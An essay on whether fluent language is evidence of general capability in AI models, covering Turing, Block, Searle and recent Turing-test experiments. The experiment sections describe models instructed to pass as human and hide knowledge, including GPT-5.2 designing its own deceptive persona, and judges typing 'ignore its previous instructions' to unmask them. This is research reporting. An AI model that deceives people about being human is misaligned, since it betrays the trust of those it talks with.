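# Linguistic Competence as Evidence of General Capability in AI

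## Linguistic competence, general capability and what counts as evidence

Linguistic competence is command of a language. General capability is the ability to perform well across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. In people the two usually occur together, and in everyday conversation people rely on one as a guide to the other. For example, a listener who hears "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" assumes that the speaker knows a law and has applied it to a case. Large language models can now write such sentences in any quantity. They are neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Evidence is needed to determine whether the same assumption holds for them.

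In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Mahowald, Blank and colleagues name two fallacies that come from treating language and thought as one thing. The "good at language, so good at thought" fallacy is to assume that anything that produces long, coherent text must have rich knowledge and reasoning ability. The "bad at thought, so bad at language" fallacy is to assume that a model that reasons poorly must also be a poor model of language. Critics commit it when they cite a system's arithmetic mistakes as proof that it has learned nothing about English. The two assumptions are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other, so a single fluent system that cannot think would refute both.

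That refutation would not rule out a different inference, from poor speech to poor thinking. Kyle Mahowald and Anna Ivanova, the two lead authors, discussed this inference in a 2022 article for The Conversation. They write that listeners often assume people with foreign accents are less intelligent, and that deaf signers and people who stutter face similar prejudices. To illustrate fluency without sense, the article describes how they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, to explain why peanut butter and feathers taste great together. Its response was that both have "a nutty flavor" and that the smoothness of the peanut butter offsets the texture of the feathers. Its paragraph on peanut butter and pineapple was just as fluent, so a reader could not have used fluency to tell the sensible answer from the absurd one.

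### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic competence in two to separate language from thought. The first part, formal linguistic competence, is getting a language's sounds or spelling, word forms, grammar and word meanings right. An English speaker says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", making the verb agree with "dogs" rather than the closer singular noun, "bedroom". The same speaker rejects "a days" but accepts "a beautiful five days in New York", which no general rule about articles predicts.

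Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. Mahowald and colleagues illustrate it with Wittgenstein's example of the single word "Water!", which might come from a thirsty person in a desert, a hiker warning a friend of a hidden stream or an impatient diner. The word's form and dictionary meaning are the same each time, so to understand it a hearer has to work out the situation and what the speaker wants. Functional competence therefore draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, the ability to keep track of a situation and an understanding of other people.

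The definition of formal competence covers only the language itself, so a system could in principle have it without reasoning at all, and researchers can investigate whether any real system does. Mahowald and colleagues define functional competence as the non-linguistic cognitive functions that people need when they use language in real circumstances. Those functions include reasoning, so the link between functional competence and reasoning is true by definition and not something research could discover. The open question therefore concerns formal competence and its visible sign, fluency, which is well-formed, coherent and natural output.

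The border between formal and functional competence is not perfectly sharp. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and of their combinations as formal, and general conceptual knowledge, such as recognising what a picture shows, as functional. In one of their borderline examples, models of the period handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" well, yet could fail to infer that if the syntax has improved, the semantics has too.

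They divide competence at this point because of evidence from neurology, in particular a double dissociation, in which some people lose ability A and keep B while others lose B and keep A. Half of this pattern would be weak evidence, because B might simply be easier and survive damage for longer. Both halves together rule that out and suggest that the two abilities rest on different mechanisms. People with severe aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke, may lose almost all their words and still play chess or do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can go on speaking while they lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even in tests that use pictures.

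A division in the human brain does not establish how a network trained on text is organised, and Mahowald and colleagues do not claim that it does. They found that the functional competence of models from 2023 and early 2024 was patchy, but they explicitly declined to call such competence unattainable. Text contains so much of people's knowledge and reasoning that a system might acquire a good deal of both from text alone.

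### How a language model is trained

Developers begin by collecting and filtering text, which they split into tokens, short pieces that are often words or parts of words. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the token that followed and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months and up to trillions of examples, and it produces a base model. Post-training then prepares the model for use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can depend on human preferences or on a check that a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. Developers have also trained "reasoning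 systems" to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Last, they connect the model to other software, such as a web browser or a memory store.

Fluency comes early in this sequence. Mahowald and colleagues observe that formal competence appears in models trained on word prediction alone, whereas functional skills often need the later stages. A small experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) illustrates how wide the gap between stages can be. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had to work out whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing, throughout next-token training, then rose as soon as reinforcement learning began. The network learned from strings of digits, not prose,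 so the result bears only indirectly on fluency. Still, it suggests how two models with much the same pre-training and equally good English could differ greatly in the problems they can solve.

### Fluency, language training and success at tasks

Arguments about AI and language often conflate three facts about a system that support different conclusions: its output is fluent, it learned from a vast amount of language, and it succeeds at hard tasks posed in words.

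Fluency is a property of the text, and a wrong answer can be fluent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints two responses, adapted from real ones and both in good English, to a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system without a reasoning stage answered "sugar cube", fitted each clue to that answer (sugar is white, but looks dark once it is in the coffee) and praised the wordplay. A reasoning system tried and rejected a pencil and a candle before reaching the coffee bean.

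There is a stronger case for counting a system's training on language as evidence of general capability than for counting its fluency. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) that Agüera y Arcas suggests language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the evidence lies in what a network had to learn to predict text so well. Fluent output is a by-product, and even a program that has learned nothing can produce it by playing back sentences a person wrote.

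When a model succeeds at a hard task, the evidence is the correct answer, so a valid proof counts for as much in clumsy English as in elegant English. But verbal tests make it hard to separate reasoning from linguistic skill. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) raise this difficulty in *Large Language Models* against the claim that models have mastered language but not thought. A person with aphasia can show thought without words, for instance by composing music. Researchers were testing the reasoning of language models through written prompts, so each score mixed linguistic skill and reasoning in unknown proportions. A model might pass by exploiting a verbal relation between question and answer that a human test-taker would never use, or fail because of how a question was phrased. Van Dijk and colleagues still consider the distinction between formal and functional competence useful,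 whatever one thinks of its basis in the brain.

The difficulty has eased somewhat since 2023, because testers can now inspect what a system has made. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can lay out a printed circuit board and build a three-dimensional city scene. The instructions are still given in words, but whether a circuit board works does not depend on how well its designer writes.

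### Measuring the strength of a sign

An inference that sometimes fails can still be good evidence. What matters is how often it fails, and the standard measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For fluency as a sign of some ability, the ratio is

P(fluent | has the ability) ÷ P(fluent | lacks the ability).

James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, points out that the strength of evidence depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, not on their absolute size. If one observation is a thousand times rarer than another under both hypotheses, the two observations are equally strong evidence. So even if nearly all capable systems are fluent, we can't judge how strongly fluency indicates capability without knowing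 what share of incapable systems are fluent.

In an example with invented numbers, an assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a system can plan a long project. Fluency is found in 99 percent of systems that can plan and 5 percent of those that cannot, so the likelihood ratio is 99 ÷ 5, or 19.8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 4.95 to 1, so if the assessor finds that the system is fluent, they should raise the probability to about 83 percent.

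If fluent machines become common, so that 95 percent of the systems that cannot plan are fluent too, the ratio falls to 99 ÷ 95, or about 1.04. Observing fluency then raises the assessor's estimate that the system can plan from 20 percent to only about 21. The system itself has not changed, and capable systems are as fluent as before, but fluency is now little evidence of planning ability because most systems that cannot plan are also fluent.

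Lack of fluency is a separate observation with its own ratio. The table shows the assessor's conclusion after each observation, starting from 20 percent each time. It also includes a case in which many capable systems speak badly or not at all.

| Invented case | Fluent, among systems with the ability | Fluent, among systems without it | Probability after fluent output | Probability after non-fluent output |
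|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent machines are rare | 99% | 5% | 83% | 0.3% |
| Fluent machines are common | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| Many capable systems are not fluent | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |

When fluent machines are common, fluent output is almost no evidence of general capability, but garbled output still lowers the probability from 20 percent to 5. How much garbled or missing speech should count depends mainly on what share of capable minds or machines do not speak well. People underestimate this share when they underrate someone who stutters.

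In real cases, the denominator of the ratio is the hard part to estimate. An assessor needs a measure of ability that does not depend on fluency, and has to choose a comparison group. A fluent system looks remarkable compared with the chatbots of the 1960s but ordinary compared with the language models of 2026.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) documents a similar change in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large online labour platform. Before language models spread, tailoring a proposal to the job post took effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion among hired workers.

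In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the effects of an AI letter-writing tool introduced on the same platform in April 2023. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as expected, since employers could not tell which letters were which. Employers relied more on workers' records on the platform instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22 percent. Both studies deal with human ability and with tailoring, which is narrower than fluency, so their figures do not carry over to judgements about AI systems, but in those judgements too, a sign of ability loses its force once those who lack the ability can easily produce it.

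### What depends on the answer

Such judgements are sometimes used in claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. There is no generally accepted definition or test of AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divided into ten equally weighted domains, one of which is reading and writing. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned full marks in that domain but only 57 percent overall. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already amount to AGI. According to Erika Johnson of the university, they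 treated adequate conversation as the first tier of evidence, below expert problem solving.

AI companies now make these claims too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI.

Safety rules also depend on judgements of capability. Many set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a law or a company's own policy requires extra precautions. An assessor who infers too much from fluency will impose those precautions on harmless systems, and one who assumes that dangerous systems converse well may miss the danger in a system that produces little language. Fried reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, where the test was whether it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. European Union guidance, however,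 uses the ability to generate language, together with the amount of computation used in training, to help decide which models count as general-purpose.

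## Philosophical arguments about conversation as a test of mind

The idea of testing a machine by its use of language is three centuries older than the computer. In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes asked how anyone could tell a real person from a machine built to look and move like one, and his first answer was to talk to it. Philosophers have argued about such tests ever since, often misunderstanding one another because they want the test to detect different things. Some ask whether a machine understands, meaning that its words are about something for the machine itself and not only for its readers. Others ask whether it is conscious, meaning that it has feelings or experiences, and still others ask only how capable it is. A machine might be highly capable without understanding or consciousness, so an argument against conversation as a test of consciousness may not apply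 to conversation as a test of capability.

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes granted that a machine could utter words, and even words that suited what people did to it. It might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place and cry out in pain if you touched it in another. But he thought no machine could arrange words in enough different ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. His second test was action in general: a machine might do some things better than people do, but would fail at others. The same reasoning supports both tests:

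1. A machine acts only through the arrangement of its parts, and it needs a particular arrangement for each particular action.
2. Conversation and daily life present so many different situations that no machine could, in practice, have enough arrangements for all of them.
3. Reason, by contrast, can deal with any kind of situation.
4. Therefore anything that responds suitably to whatever people say to it is using reason.

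The premises concern capability, since Descartes valued speech for the breadth of ability it reveals. His conclusion that people have a rational soul is a much larger claim. Computers have since undermined the first premise, because a program that adds applies one rule to every sum and needs no separate part for each. The second premise has held up better, and modern writers have returned to it with quantitative arguments.

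### Turing's game and Dennett's defence of it

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced it with a game. A hidden man and woman type answers to an interrogator, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to say which is which.

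Turing chose conversation because questions can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" and because typing hides looks and voice. A machine that answered like a person on every subject would therefore have matched human intellectual abilities across all those fields. In his sample exchange, the respondent declines to write a sonnet, takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives an answer 100 too low, then finds a checkmate.

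Turing's test rewards likeness to a person rather than ability as such. He expected a machine to insert mistakes into its arithmetic, since accuracy would give it away. He also conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, so he offered passing as a sufficient but not a necessary sign of thought. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

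Turing expected critics to raise consciousness, as the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had in 1949 when he said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard, taken to its extreme, nobody could know that other people think. He compared his game to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a student who has written a sonnet why it has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The student answers that "spring" would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the student objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. A student who had only memorised the first answer would probably fail the second question. The example is good support for conversation as a test of understanding but weaker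 support for it as a test of consciousness, because examiners already assume that their students are conscious.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the test its best-known defence in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). He compared it to a quick test for a great city: on a day chosen at random, can a visitor hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish? None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers them all will normally offer a great deal more. His case for a short conversation works in the same way:

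1. The judge may ask about anything, so a machine's designers cannot prepare for particular questions.
2. Sensible answers draw on knowledge of the world, an understanding of what people want and the ability to make inferences.
3. Nothing could keep giving such answers without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.
4. Therefore a short conversation, if nobody restricts its subject, is strong evidence of broad ability.

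Of these arguments, Dennett's bears most directly on capability. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, a sentence in which a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. A reader takes "they" to mean the group, but if "advocated" becomes "feared", the reader takes it to mean the committee. Grammar allows both readings, so the reader must know something about committees and parades. Dennett's argument depends on how hard it is to give such answers without the underlying abilities. He recognised that cheating was possible in principle, and compared it to a small town getting onto his list of great cities by hiring some musicians, a team and a cook, and renting a Rembrandt.

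### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a conversation test without being intelligent. He began by pointing out that judges are gullible. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. To avoid relying on poor judges for his argument, Block granted his opponents a test in which every reply really is sensible, whatever the interrogator types.

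Block then imagined programmers who list everything an interrogator could type first in an hour-long conversation. They write one sensible reply to each remark, perhaps the reply that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. They do the same for everything the interrogator could type next, and continue until they have a tree of conversations that fill the hour. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the next stored line.

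1. This machine can reply sensibly to anything that an interrogator types within the hour.
2. It only looks up replies that other people composed, so it has no intelligence of its own.
3. Therefore the ability to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched such a machine in 1956, as Shieber (2006) notes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* The objection applies to Descartes's test as well as Turing's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

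Block accepts that a machine designed by people would have an intelligence of its own if it had general methods for learning and solving problems, as children do although their parents raised them. He objects to the machine with stored replies because those replies are only echoes. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in the game against the other. The man appears to be a brilliant player, but if one grandmaster left the room, the man would not know what to do next.

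Block used "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, and his argument does not depend on whether the machine has feelings. The argument bears indirectly on capability. Within the hour, the machine's answers are as good as its programmers' own, and someone who needed advice could safely take it. But the machine's abilities end where the programmers' list ends, and a judge who saw only good answers would have no warning of this limit. How a system produces its answers therefore matters even to someone who cares only about performance, because it affects how the system will perform on questions nobody has asked yet.

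### How large the machine would have to be

The tree grows extremely fast. Suppose that an interrogator had only 100 possible remarks at each of 40 turns. The number of branches would be

100⁴⁰ = (10²)⁴⁰ = 10⁸⁰,

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real interrogators have far more than 100 options. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. He did not think this mattered. His target was a definition of intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible.

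Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that point. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) he agrees that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test is therefore not a logical proof of intelligence. But he argues that it can still rule out memorisation with near certainty:

1. A machine that does well in many conversations chosen at random can almost certainly handle a large share of all possible conversations.
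2. To handle a large share by memory alone, it would need an amount of storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.
3. For conversations of a minute or more, that amount exceeds what the universe could hold.
4. Therefore a machine that does well in many such conversations is not working from a stored list of replies.

The first premise rests on ordinary statistics. Suppose that a machine has the general ability if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and that a judge passes it only if it responds sensibly in at least three-quarters of a random sample of *k* conversations. The probability that a machine without the ability will pass is then less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

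The third premise comes from physics. Shieber uses a result from quantum gravity, that a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, to estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits. To be safe, he raises this to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a conversation of *n* characters can go in about 2ⁿ different ways. This number passes 10²⁰⁰ at around 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. The conclusion depends little on this estimate, since even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be only about 800 words.

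The tree of 10⁸⁰ branches would fit within Shieber's lower estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits, but only because the interrogator makes so few remarks. If the interrogator could choose from Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, the tree would reach 10¹²⁰ branches by the eighth remark. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for the time signals take to cross such a large store, which cuts the limit from about 37 seconds to about 27. For a store with a one-mile radius and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, he calculates a limit of less than six seconds.

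The same arithmetic applies to a language model. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough to cover every possible conversation up to about 44 characters, or nine words. If the model sustains a sensible conversation for an hour on subjects that the judge picks freely, it must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations.

That conclusion is useful but limited. Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument and has not shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. A program could use many methods that fall between a complete list of replies and human reasoning. Block suggested one, a modest tree of stored replies combined with tricks like ELIZA's, and thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble in long conversations. By Shieber's statistics, judges would expose such a machine if they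 drew their questions at random from everything anyone could ask, but real judges start with greetings and move on to familiar subjects, where a limited stock of replies works best. Shieber also points out that a transcript proves little to anyone but the judge, because a presenter can keep to subjects the program handles well.

### Searle's room and Bender and Koller's octopus

John Searle's argument would apply even to a machine that passed every test. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back based on the shapes of the symbols he receives. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's.

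1. Searle carries out the program and understands no Chinese.
2. A computer that runs the same program has nothing more, as far as understanding goes, than he has.
3. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Proponents of the reply objected that a person who memorised such a program might contain a second system that understood Chinese even though the person did not. Block also disagreed with Searle. He thought that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, provided their internal states affect one another as ours do.

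According to Shieber, Searle believes that the room lacks intentionality, the property by which thoughts are about things, while Dennett objected that Searle was really talking about consciousness. Who is right makes no difference to the room's capability, because Searle stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. A correct medical diagnosis or working instructions for a weapon would be just as helpful or dangerous whether or not anything in the room understood them.

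The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and replies to the other speaker itself. The octopus manages small talk well enough, but when the speaker reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot work out a useful answer because it does not know what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to.

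1. The meaning of an expression is its link to what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language.
2. A system that learns only from the form of messages never observes that link.
3. The form alone does not contain enough information to recover it.
4. Therefore a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

The argument's conclusion is about understanding, but the bear example also leads to a prediction about capability, that a system without meaning will fail when it has to deal with something new. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its replies were no help. Current chatbots readily give practical advice in reply to the same message. Their training text goes far beyond two people's small talk and includes descriptions of bears and instructions for making things. Many have also learned from images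 and from feedback on their answers, so they no longer meet the argument's condition that a system learns from form alone.

The prediction about performance has therefore held up poorly, at least for requests of this kind. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning can still deny that a text-only model understands its advice. But if the advice works, that denial, like Searle's, no longer implies anything about what the model can do.

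### When a machine learns from the people it imitates

Dennett assumed that faking a good conversation would be harder than acquiring the abilities behind it. That was reasonable when programmers had to write a machine's tricks by hand and guess what judges would ask. But language models learn from text that includes answers to many of the questions a judge might think of, so a model could answer them well without having the abilities they were meant to test.

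In *What Has Feelings?* (2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who work on animal minds, describe this difficulty for claims about sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Researchers look for behavioural signs of feeling in animals, such as tending a wound. A crab does not learn to tend its wound from human descriptions of pain, so imitation of people cannot explain its behaviour. But a language model has learned from many such descriptions, so it can produce the signs that people associate with feeling whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. It does not require any intention to deceive, because a system trained to continue human text will reproduce these signs anyway.

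Training on human text therefore pushes the likelihood ratio for talk of feelings towards 1, which makes such talk weaker evidence that the system has feelings. The talk is not evidence that the system lacks feelings, since a system that had them might say the same things.

The problem is less severe for capability. A model could imitate pain without feeling it, but a model that produces a correct proof has solved the problem, wherever the method came from. Training does weaken the inference from success on the problems a judge happened to pose to success on others. Winograd's sentence about the parade permit has been in print for decades, often with an explanation of the answer. A model that interprets it correctly may have worked out who would advocate violence, or may have picked up the answer from one of those discussions. A newly written sentence that depends on different common knowledge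 would be better evidence, and a task whose outcome can be checked would be better still. Block made the general point, before such models existed, that performance is misleading to the degree that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. In a language model, that degree is unknown and can differ from one question to the next.

### Rapaport on whether passing shows intelligence

Language models have passed some versions of the Turing test. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, argues that there is no single Turing test to pass, and that a pass reflects the judge's response to the output as much as any property of the machine. He gives the example of a user who talked to ELIZA while pretending to be Hamlet. The program happened to repeat an earlier remark when it seemed apt, and the user replied that they had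 never thought of that, although the insight about the play was their own.

Rapaport divides judges into the credulous and the incredulous, and links them to Dennett's contrast between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Credulous judges chat with a model, notice nothing inhuman and treat it as intelligent. Incredulous judges bring a list of things that an intelligent system should be able to do and look for failures. In Rapaport's view, current models pass with credulous judges but have not generally passed with incredulous ones. He thinks passing does not show that the models are intelligent, and that whether they "really" are matters less than how people treat their output. He was once impressed by Google's AI-generated summary about the actor David Alan Grier, until he checked it and found that it had merged the actor with a professor of the same name.

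Rapaport's own list has 18 entries, including the ability to make and carry out plans, act without a prompt, revise beliefs, remember earlier conversations and use a model of the world. He acknowledges that models improve almost daily and that parts of the list may be out of date. Some are, since AI agents now routinely plan and carry out long tasks. Other entries fit poorly with his view that a judge should consider only output, because he supports them with claims about internal machinery, which Block thought relevant. He discounts models' inferences because no dedicated reasoning module produces them, and their corrections of earlier statements because no belief-revision module makes them.

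Rapaport's emphasis on the judge's response suits the word "intelligent", which has no agreed definition, better than it suits capability. Two judges may disagree about whether Turing's imaginary witness was thinking, but anyone who sets up the chess position can confirm that the move gives checkmate.

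## Experiments on how people judge a fluent machine

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited ordinary people as judges for the Turing test and recorded what they asked. Arguments about the test often assume a judge who questions the machine hard. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first machines to pass the test in its standard form, in which a person and a machine compete to seem human.

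### The three-party test

Each interrogator exchanged typed messages on a split screen with two witnesses at once, a person and an AI system, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the person, so random guessing would give it 50 percent. Earlier tests of language models often had only one witness per interrogator, which is easier for the machine because the interrogator has to compare it with an idea of how people talk instead of an actual person.

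The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. They produced 1,023 usable games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that responds to keywords. Every language model received the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, Jones and Bergen also told GPT-4.5 and Llama to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

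| System | Persona | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None possible | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups, so interrogators were more likely to choose it than the real person. Llama's 56 percent is harder to interpret, because interrogators who weren't paying attention would also produce a figure near 50 percent. The experiment included ELIZA to rule this out, and interrogators picked the person over ELIZA in 77 percent of games, so most of them were trying and could detect a weak imitation.

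Five minutes might be too short to expose a better machine, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each with 205 Prolific participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, Llama 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. Llama had won 65 percent of its five-minute games on Prolific, but chance could explain the drop.

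Whether a system passes also depends on the threshold. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out that Turing's forecast of 70 percent correct identification was not his criterion for a pass. If it had been, GPT-4.5 would have passed overall even without the persona, since interrogators identified the person in only 64 percent of those games. The same paper describes a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a model. Players identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent when the partner was a model.

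### What the judges asked and noticed

The interrogators rarely tested the witnesses' intellectual abilities. In 61 percent of games they made small talk about things like jobs and daily activities, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 percent of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning, like those about arithmetic and chess in Turing's sample exchange.

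The most common reason interrogators gave for their judgments, at 27 percent, was linguistic style, such as a typing error or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Another 23 percent of reasons concerned the flow of the conversation, such as one witness avoiding questions repeatedly. Some interrogators could give no reason beyond a feeling.

Interrogators' usual questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least effective, perhaps because models have read so much about both. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges. Verdicts were also more accurate than most when interrogators chose a witness as the human because it did not know something, so a model may have to hide some of its knowledge to pass. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because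 it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

### One model, two results

The persona improved GPT-4.5's record from 50 wins and 91 losses to 185 wins and 69 losses, multiplying its odds of winning by almost five. The model had the same parameters and the same knowledge of chess, law or chemistry in both conditions, so the difference between failing and passing came from how it presented itself.

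Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that follows a list of keyword rules and cannot add two numbers. Ranking systems by their win rates in the table would therefore put a modern language model level with ELIZA. Yet in an earlier two-party test that Jones and Bergen cite, judges took GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77 percent of the time.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the result, since every program needs instructions and developers could train the same manner into a model. They also argue that superficial tricks, though they can make a machine fail, are not enough to make it succeed, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. That argument assumes that judges consider more than style. If they mostly reward slang and casual spelling, a model that uses more of both than the average volunteer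 could win on style alone. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the volunteers, who had no persona to follow, might have equalled GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. A newer model has since done both. For *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen asked GPT-5.2 to write its own instructions for a Turing test in Finnish. It proposed playing a Finn aged 18 to 35 who typed quickly, forgot details and sometimes gave evasive answers. Thirty-six participants then judged it against other participants in games that had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

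The study had so few games that it could have missed a moderate advantage for the judges. The researchers also helped the model by telling it how long the person's answer was. The judges' reasons are more informative than the overall score. In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Judges who relied on signs of a personal history, or on what they knew about language models, did somewhat better than chance.

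In earlier studies where people pretended to belong to a particular group, language was the most reliable clue, because outsiders got the local idiom slightly wrong. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to make similar mistakes, since models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. Their judges apparently expected this too, so they treated good everyday Finnish as proof that the writer was a person, although the model could also write it well.

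### From one answer to the next task

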